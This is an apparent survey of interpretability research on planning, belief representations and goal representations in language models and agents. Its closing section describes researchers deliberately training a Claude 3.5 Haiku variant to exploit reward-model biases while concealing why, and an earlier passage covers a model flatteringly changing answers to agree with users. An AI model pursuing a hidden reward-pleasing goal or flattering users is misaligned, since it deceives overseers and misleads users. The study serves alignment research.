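- **How early the preparation starts.** A model could pass the first test by choosing its rhyme two or three words before the end. "Golden" is enough to make "light" likely. The test doesn't show that the model had chosen "light" at the line break.
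- **Topic.** Many words that rhyme with "light" concern brightness or darkness. Steering towards that sound could shift the subject of the line, and the subject could then favour those words without any planning. Maar and colleagues replaced groups of first lines in which too many ended on the same word, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.
- **The quality of the steering.** Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, and their steering reached the new rhyme less reliably. A partial change to the rhyme might not have been enough to bring about any preparation.

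Planning over short distances would explain most of both results. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of it. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular rhyme word was active in Qwen-3 14B shortly before the model wrote that word. For example, a "night" feature was active before "in the night". When they used such features to steer models on ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced phrases that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and had adapted to it.

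In one Gemma3 27B couplet, steering also had an earlier effect. It had already changed the model's preferred next word after the first word of the line, although the full set of probabilities was still similar. This shows that the rhyme can influence a line early, but not that the early words help produce the rhyme. A simple extension of the regeneration test would be to remove the last two words, then the last three, and so on, to find how many can be removed before the remaining words stop leading to the rhyme.

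### Choosing a noun before its article

The cue objection is weaker for the sentence about the person who handles financial records, because the prompt doesn't contain the word "accountant" for the model to look up. The model has to infer the noun, or at least something about it, before it can reliably choose "an".

All the Qwen-3 models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time. Among the five models whose features Hanna and Ameisen studied, only the 14B model got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Suppressing or amplifying the features for the planned noun changed how likely "an" was, but had little effect on sentences that needed "a". Since "a" is more common, a model can use it by default and needs the plan only to write "an".

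The 4B and 8B models also had some of these planning features. Far fewer of the features were active when the models got "an" wrong than when they got it right, which suggests that the mechanism existed but didn't always switch on.

A similar task shows that a model can calculate an answer without preparing for it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is 1". The smallest models wrote "are 1". They had calculated the number correctly but hadn't used it to choose the verb. This task also answers a possible objection to the first one, that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit and plan nothing. That explanation is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

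Maar and colleagues found a comparable effect in all 23 models. They asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale" and steered at or near the end of the question. Steering made the models use the target noun more often, and their choice between "a" and "an" shifted to match. A version of the cue objection applies here too, because the steering might have changed how the model understood the question. If the question now seemed to be about a sea animal, the model could have worked out "whale" anew.

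They also tried a question about seven keys, four of which were lost. Gemma3 27B would normally answer "there are 3". When the researchers steered it at the question mark towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb. But this effect was unusually large. Across all the test questions, steering changed the number at most 9% of the time.

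Success with one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee success with another. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features for Spanish nouns, and changing them hardly affected the choice between "el" and "la". In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, much like "head" in "four head of cattle". Swapping the features for planned nouns produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases in the least responsive models and 52% in the most responsive. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan one common task at a time rather than acquiring a single general planning mechanism.

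### Code, and how far ahead models prepare

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both of the study's conditions for planning. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined with information about the rhyme and about compulsion ("had to grab it"). This fits Jacopin's results for a model of the same size and family.

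The same model seemed to plan in some short Python programs. Of 60 tasks it could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left out ambiguous cases, such as when the future token already appeared in the prompt or when steering produced nonsense. In one planning task, the model had to put the digits of a number in the order that makes it largest. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote any code. Subtracting that feature made the model begin with "max_num =" instead, and the program failed.

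Some of the other examples are less convincing. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the researchers traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to a feature in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. A first-layer feature can reflect very little processing, so this one seems more likely to be part of how the model reads the instructions than a plan for the formula. The study's definition doesn't rule this out, because a cue in the instructions could also promote the later token and change the words in between.

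Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead models prepare without choosing a future word to look for. They compressed groups of activations into a limited set of codes and calculated the mutual information between the codes for different parts of the computation:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

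Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often code *a* in one part occurs with code *b* in the other, and the sum covers every pair of codes. The result is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. When a task required looking further ahead, activations from before the output contained more information about later tokens. When only local grammar mattered, they mostly contained information about the next token. The activations also kept information about correct continuations that the model didn't write, similar to the shortlist in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

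Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. This caution is necessary because the method involves no intervention, so activations early in a text could share information with later ones just because both depend on the same prompt.

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) applies probes and steering to another kind of future choice, which option will be correct when a model writes a multiple-choice question. It tests whether the model's activations during the question itself already determine that option. This is mainly a test of forward planning, since a question can read the same whether the answer is A or C.

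### What size and training seem to change

Although the studies reach different conclusions, their findings on open models are fairly consistent. A model can carry information about a rhyme without using it to plan. Larger models are better at choosing a short word to suit the noun that follows. In verse, preparation is clearest late in the line, and the evidence that these models choose a particular word at the line break is still much weaker than it is for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

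Larger models rhyme more often, score higher on most of the planning measures that Maar and colleagues used, and choose "an" more reliably. But size doesn't explain which models use the newline, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1 70B doesn't. Tokenization doesn't explain it either. Gemma models split a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama models combine them into one, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and, unlike the 27B model, don't use the newline. Jacopin compared two models and suggested that a model might need more than 16 layers to settle on a rhyme and keep to it. But the two models also differed in other ways, and the July 2026 correction calls this only a hypothesis.

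The effect of instruction tuning depends on the task. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models generally scored higher than base models on rhyme planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen-3 models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the tuned ones were much better at choosing between "is" and "are". They suggest that the first task is closer to ordinary text and the second involves arithmetic, which tuning emphasises.

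In the coding study, the base version of Gemma-2 2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often still planned, but sometimes for the wrong thing. On the tetrahedral numbers, features for both "2" and a minus sign were active, and the model wrote an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct one. They conclude that tuning improves the choice between plans rather than creating the ability to plan. The evidence is limited, since they used only 24 tasks and chose them because the tuned model could solve them.

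Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why ordinary training might do little to encourage planning. During training on existing text, a model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it gets a small penalty for that one token, but it still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, a model has to continue from the words it chose, so a poor choice early on can spoil the whole answer.

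Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found some evidence that training affects how far ahead a model prepares. Models trained to predict several tokens at once were modestly less short-sighted than models trained to predict only the next one. Researchers could test the suggestion about reinforcement learning by running the same planning tests on one model before and after that training.

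## How could a belief be told apart from stored information?

A model that reads "The city of Paris is in Australia" has to keep track of the sentence to continue the text, but it doesn't have to believe it. Its activations may also carry the information that the sentence is false, perhaps because false sentences tend to appear in different contexts from true ones, but even that might not be a belief. A librarian can shelve a medical book under "discredited theories" because of the label on its spine, without having any opinion about the theory. If she believed the theory was false, the belief would also affect other things she did, such as whether she warned a friend not to try the treatment.

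### Four requirements

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a language model internally tags sentences as true or false and uses those tags when generating text. They propose four requirements for calling such a tag a belief, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the tags are mostly right about things the model ought to know. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can test for it by training a probe on settled facts and trying it on new ones. But on settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online or being what most Westerners believe. Disputed claims could separate these properties from truth, but nobody has the answers needed to score them.

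*Coherence* means that the tags are consistent with one another. If the model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that tags "even" as likely should tag "odd" as unlikely. However, tags that tracked what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, could also pass this test, because those beliefs are fairly coherent.

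*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the tags works across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on statements about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model could track the truth differently in every subject, but researchers would then have no way to read its beliefs about a new subject.

*Use* means that the model relies on the tags as a believer would. Suppose a prompt describes rain and offers a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should choose the newspaper. This is the hardest requirement to test, because a belief's effects depend on the system's goals. A model trying to deceive someone needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will write different things.

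### The search for a truth direction

Early studies relied on only one or two of these requirements. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern in the activations that gave coherent answers, without using labels for which answers were true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network as a probe on statements labelled true or false. The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a *truth direction*, a direction in the activations along which true statements lie further than false ones.

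Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that the first two methods, Azaria and Mitchell's probes and the method of Burns and colleagues, were unreliable on sentences containing negations. Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations.

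Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the models rather than the probes. They trained simple probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The standard for success was weak, since it required only an AUROC above 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

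The choice of layer may explain some of these failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on such statements but classified negated ones almost exactly backwards. They seemed to respond to whether the city and the country go together, regardless of the word "not". By the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both kinds. Bao and colleagues had tested models of this size at layer 12, where this change was still under way.

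In later layers, some probes worked surprisingly well on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. But probes did badly when the model had to keep count. One trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model had information about which of these statements were true, but in a different form. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction greatly. These results count against a strong form of uniformity, at least in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

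A probe's score also needs to be compared with the score possible from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates this baseline for the probes Marks and Tegmark had trained on two models. A classifier given only the words, trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, got every answer wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers come first in true sentences. On the same test, the smaller model's probe got 7% right and the larger model's got 55%. But when the probes were trained on both kinds of statement, they got 97% right on Spanish–English translations, compared with 49% from the wording alone. Training on opposite statements seems to stop a probe from relying on superficial cues.

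### Truth in stories and in flattery

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and subject-specific truth directions. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

The probes' success with fiction makes it less clear that they were finding beliefs. In the fictional data, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. Someone who knows the story believes that this happens in it, but doesn't believe that anyone really carried such a ring. A direction that groups this sentence with facts about boiling water may represent something like "correct in this context". Poulis and colleagues cite a finding that adding a premise before a statement can change a probe's output. This would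 happen whether the model believed the premise or only supposed it for the sake of argument, and Chalmers wants researchers to be able to tell these two apart.

The same probes almost completely failed to detect flattery, scoring only about 0.55. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which the model answered a science question one way, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. If the model still believed its first answer, a probe for belief should have shown that it was now writing something it took to be false. Perhaps the model had changed its mind, or perhaps it represented this kind of falsehood differently. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on flattery too, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

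The evidence about use is mixed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which steering along a truth direction made models more truthful. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured

ln(probability of the correct answer / probability of a wrong answer)

Steering along directions specific to one subject raised this by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with flattery, which the questions didn't test. It may also be a blend of specific directions, with only the specific ones affecting the output. Either way, the direction that best meets the uniformity requirement does badly on the use requirement.

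### Belief as a probability

Beliefs also come in degrees. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*, so someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain has a credence of 0.25. Credences should change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule specifies by how much. Researchers can therefore train a network on data from a random process they designed, calculate the credences an ideal observer would have at each step, and check whether the network's activations match them.

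Suppose a dealer tosses one of two coins. Coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time and coin 2 lands heads 20% of the time. After each toss, there is a 10% chance that the dealer switches coins. An observer knows all this but sees only heads or tails. If **η** is the observer's pair of probabilities for the two coins, the rule for updating it after a result *x* is

**η**′ = **η***T*(*x*) / (sum of the entries of **η***T*(*x*))

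*T*(*x*) is a table. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a dealer holding coin *i* gets result *x* and has coin *j* for the next toss. For heads, the entries are

- row 1: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- row 2: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The observer starts with (0.5, 0.5). After one head, the entry for coin 1 is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37, and the entry for coin 2 is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.13. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26). Repeating the calculation gives the other rows of this table:

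| Results so far | Probability that the dealer now has coin 1 | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Heads, tails | 0.43 | 0.46 |

After a head and a tail, the observer slightly favours coin 2, because the latest toss is better evidence about which coin the dealer has now.

A network trained on such sequences learns only to predict the next result, which is the last column. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that transformers also represent the middle column. They used a process with three hidden states, so each possible belief is a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the observer's probabilities reproduced the fractal. The map still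 worked when fitted to 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal disappeared, so the map hadn't created the pattern by itself.

In that process, as with the coins, the belief might just be the next-token prediction in another form. To separate the two, the researchers used a second process in which different beliefs often lead to the same prediction. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that would matter only for later predictions. This time, no single layer held all the beliefs, which were spread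 across several.

### What later work adds

Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks used these representations to update their beliefs. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran such a test in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. In their data, a cause has two equally likely values, and each of its two effects matches it with probability *p*. Seeing one effect shifts the log odds of the cause by the log odds of *p*. If *p* is 0.8, that shift is ln 4, or about 1.39. Two effects that agree shift the log odds twice as far, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Two that disagree cancel out.

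The transformers made roughly the right predictions even for some combinations of evidence that the researchers had left out of training. When the researchers altered the internal representation of the cause, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule implies. This is good evidence that the networks used the representation to make their predictions, though each network had only 4,051 parameters.

Networks don't seem to follow Bayes' rule exactly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains that an attention head can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens, whereas Bayes' rule combines them in sequence. The middle of the network therefore holds an approximation. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained one transformer 100 times longer than Shai and colleagues had. Its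 representation moved closer to the ideal beliefs for tens of millions of steps, then moved slightly away and appeared to level off.

A network could keep track of many uncertain things at once by holding a separate belief about each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent hidden processes running together. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only 10. The trained networks used about 10, with a separate set of directions for each process.

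Ordinary language is much harder to study, because nobody can write down the hidden process behind it. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by steering a language model along one of eight features at a time as it wrote. The features were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to a neighbour. A new transformer trained on this text partly learned to track which feature was active. A linear map from its activations explained 49% of the variation in an ideal observer's probabilities. For a transformer trained on text in which the active feature could switch to any other, the figure was still 41%, so most of the match came from recognising the current feature and little from predicting the next one. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, and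 found 13 groups of features that might represent beliefs of this kind, but calls the evidence preliminary.

### A world model that researchers could edit

In an earlier experiment that involved no uncertainty, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could identify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Li and colleagues also edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board.

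The network therefore used its representation of the board. This was easier to test than belief in general because the rules determine which moves should change when a disc changes colour. With a belief such as "umbrellas help keep people dry", how the output should change depends on the model's goal.

### Do these representations guide action?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, and support this by going through five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

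- The internal states carry information about the world, as the Othello probes show.
- They help cause the system's behaviour, because changing them changes the output.
- The system can reason with them in familiar ways.
- Their structure mirrors what they represent. For example, models' representations of colours and directions are related to one another much as the colours and directions are.
- They arose through a process of selection, in this case training.

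Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could represent the world even though its training only rewards it for predicting text. They say the common objection that it can't confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but people still came to track the truth about many things because it was useful.

This is a strong case for representation, but meeting the conditions doesn't establish belief. A map in a car's navigation system carries information about roads, shares their structure and affects the route, but where the car goes also depends on the destination. Belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether language models have them.

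More recent evidence strengthens the case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely the disease was and others about what to decide under different stakes. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking if the probability of disease is above one in three. If the bet wins 19 points instead, it is worth taking above one in 20.

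Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet.

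This comes close to the test for belief described at the start, because the same degree of belief led to different decisions when the goals changed. But the goals came from the prompt, and each decision was a single answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would rely on the belief while pursuing an aim of its own. Smolin and Wilder also studied only what the models wrote, so a sceptic could say the models were predicting what a consistent person would answer. However, a model that did this reliably would need something that worked very much like a degree of belief.

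The experiment suggests where to look for such a state. In two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities given for the same case depended on the reasoning the model had just written, so that part of the belief must depend on the activations produced by that text. Researchers could look for activations that match the inferred degree of belief, then change them and see whether all 16 answers shift together. A decision should change only if the new probability crosses the threshold set by the stakes. Changing the stakes should alter the decision but leave those activations roughly unchanged.

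## Can an agent's goal be found in its activations?

To search for a goal, researchers reverse that experiment. They change the state they suspect is the goal, leave the system's information about the world unchanged, and see whether the system now acts to bring about a different outcome.

Suppose someone examining Janet's brain found a state that always occurs when she sets off to the fridge for a mango. It might be her desire for a mango, her belief that the mangoes are in the fridge, or a habit of opening the fridge when she is hungry. Altering the state would help tell these apart. If it is the desire, and the change makes her want a pear instead, she should go wherever she thinks the pears are, which could be the fridge one day and the shop the next. If it is the belief, she will look for mangoes somewhere else. If it is the habit, she will do the same new thing each time, whether or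 not it gets her any fruit.

A test for a goal should apply the same edit in varied situations and check that the agent takes whichever actions serve the new goal in each. A change of route alone doesn't show that the goal has changed. When Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent onto a longer path, it still headed for the same place, so they had changed its plan but not its goal.

A goal may also not be represented in the activations. If a network has only ever pursued one target, its weights could turn the target's location into moves towards it. The activations would have to represent the location, but they wouldn't need to represent the goal of reaching it.

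### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find a goal inside a network. It studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner, so the network could have learned to pursue the cheese, the corner or both.

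When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, correctly predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after accounting for walking distance. They conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

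About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them had high values where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, though not entirely.

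Changing just one of the 32,768 activations was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the path to each target square and calculated

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the *n* moves along it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner.

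Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal. The edits pass part of the test, because the network took whatever turns led to the new target in each maze. But it behaved as if the cheese had moved, as it would if its belief about the cheese's location had changed. An agent that wanted to avoid cheese would need the same channels to track where the cheese is.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and they report that it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect, although it should have made the network more likely to go to the cheese if it encoded the strength of a desire. The result fits better with the difference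 encoding the cheese's location, since adding the same location a second time would change little.

They made a similar vector for the corner. Adding it drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. So they didn't find a vector for either goal that both strengthened the network's pursuit when added and weakened it when subtracted. The part of the goal that controls how strongly the network pursues it may be in the weights.

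### Telling a robot what not to do

A system that takes instructions is a better subject because its goal can change while its surroundings stay the same. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) studied OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's movements. They used a simulated scene with ten possible tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, and trained a probe to predict from the model's activations which task the robot would carry out.

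They then gave the robot instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", and it did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs. The probe's reading was much the same with or without the "not". A simple classifier could detect the "not" perfectly in an early layer, so the model had the information but did not act on it. Its training on these tasks had included no negated instructions.

In the other 25 runs the robot stalled, and the probe still predicted the forbidden task. Srivastava and Aqlan take this to mean that the probe detects whatever task is mentioned in the instruction. They may be right, but the robot also failed about as often on ordinary instructions, always by stalling. So it may have been trying to do the forbidden task and failing, in which case the probe was correct.

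Changing the instruction partway through a run separates the two possibilities better. The robot followed the new instruction only 35% of the time, and the probe was fairly good at detecting when it hadn't (AUROC 0.88 when comparing runs with the same pair of tasks). The probe was therefore using more than the latest instruction. But a probe given only the camera image and the instruction scored 0.87, so the extra information could have been about what the arm was already doing.

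Srivastava and Aqlan also tried to change the goal. Adding a fixed vector to the activations for the instruction's words at layer 8 made the robot carry out a different task in 12 of 18 runs. The objects hadn't moved, so this comes closer than the maze edits to changing what the system was trying to do. But editing those activations at such an early layer is not very different from rewriting the instruction. Fixed vectors and one-off patches in layers 12 to 20 failed in all 158 runs. At layer 24, overwriting the activations for every movement command worked in 15 of 18 runs, but activations that late may carry the next movement rather than the goal.

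*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports success with a single layer in four other robot models. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, then edited that layer's activations to make the robot do a chosen task. This shows that the activations can supply a goal when there is no other, but the experiment didn't test whether they can override a competing one.

### A language model in a grid

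Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text grid with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and a goal square. The model had to choose one move at a time and reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

An agent can miss the best move because it is pursuing something else or because the puzzle is too hard. To help distinguish these causes, the researchers calculated the best moves for 300 grids of varying size and difficulty. On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the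 layout, such as the goal usually being on the right.

Arghal and colleagues also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal, which is good evidence that it can pick up a means to an end. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training interferes with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

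Next they looked for a representation of the grid in the model's activations. They trained probes to predict what was on a square from its coordinates and some of the activations. On 11×11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of squares correctly and a linear probe only 39.1%, so the information seems to be encoded non-linearly. It was also coarse, since the probes placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average and were poor at finding walls.

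An inaccurate internal map could explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did (about 87% of moves were optimal on the grid and 82.5% on the map), so some of the map's errors probably come from the probe. A useful control would be to add random errors to the real grid and count how many of the wrong moves would then be right.

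Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted them all at once, so it couldn't infer later moves from its own earlier guesses. The best decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards. For runs of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning gave better results, though the decoder got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but a decoder could beat that without finding a plan, by learning that paths often continue in the same direction.

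The map's accuracy also fell, from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model from representing the layout to choosing the next action. This makes sense because the agent sees the whole grid again before every move, so it doesn't need to keep a long plan.

They ran causal tests on 7×7 grids. They moved the agent or the goal square so that a different move became best, then patched in activations from the altered grid. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had worked. Patching every layer at once did change it, but only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Patching the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and patching the token before the answer could just copy over the chosen move.

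*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Activations from the model's reasoning predicted how strongly it favoured one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But steering towards a particular action produced it in only 3.6% of cases, no better than steering in a random direction. The tests covered only some layers and directions, so the paper warns against concluding that the activations are irrelevant.

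Arghal and colleagues have good evidence that the model pursues the goal square and represents roughly where it is, but they haven't located the goal itself. Moving the square couldn't reveal it, because the model's goal was to reach "G" in every version. A more direct experiment would keep the grid the same and change the instruction from reaching the goal square to reaching the key. Researchers could then find activations that differ between the two instructions, swap them, and check on new grids whether the model heads for the other object by a sensible route.

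### A model that learned to please its grader

In those experiments, the researchers knew what the system was supposed to be doing. An agent that conceals its goal is a harder case and matters more for safety. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately built such an agent.

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers. Marks and colleagues first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and not to reveal why.

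The other five biases tested whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits. It acted on them more and more as training went on, which a model with only those habits would have no reason to do. It also became more likely to act on new biases that the researchers described in a prompt. Just as Janet changes her plan when she learns that the shop is shut, the model acted differently when it gained a new belief about what the grader likes. These results are good behavioural evidence that the model had a general goal of pleasing reward models.

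Lindsey and colleagues looked for that goal in the same study that traced the "rabbit" rhyme. They found a feature that, in ordinary documents, was active almost only when the text mentioned the Oxford study or its biases. It was also active in all 100 conversations they tried between a user and the assistant, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversational format, it was active in only one of the 100, a request for a poem about Paris. They found several related features and suppressed them together while the model was showing its biases.

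| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Telling someone who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 if they see a crime | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | Yes, for political topics | 56% | 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best soup ingredient | Yes | Chocolate | Vegetables |

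A single group of features thus supports different actions in different situations, including two that the model was never trained to perform. This is much more like a goal than a habit. But the features could instead represent the model's knowledge of the biases, which it would need whether it was trying to please a reward model or avoid pleasing one. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could describe a new bias in the prompt and then suppress the features. If the model could still say what the reward model likes but stopped acting on it, the features would be functioning as a desire.

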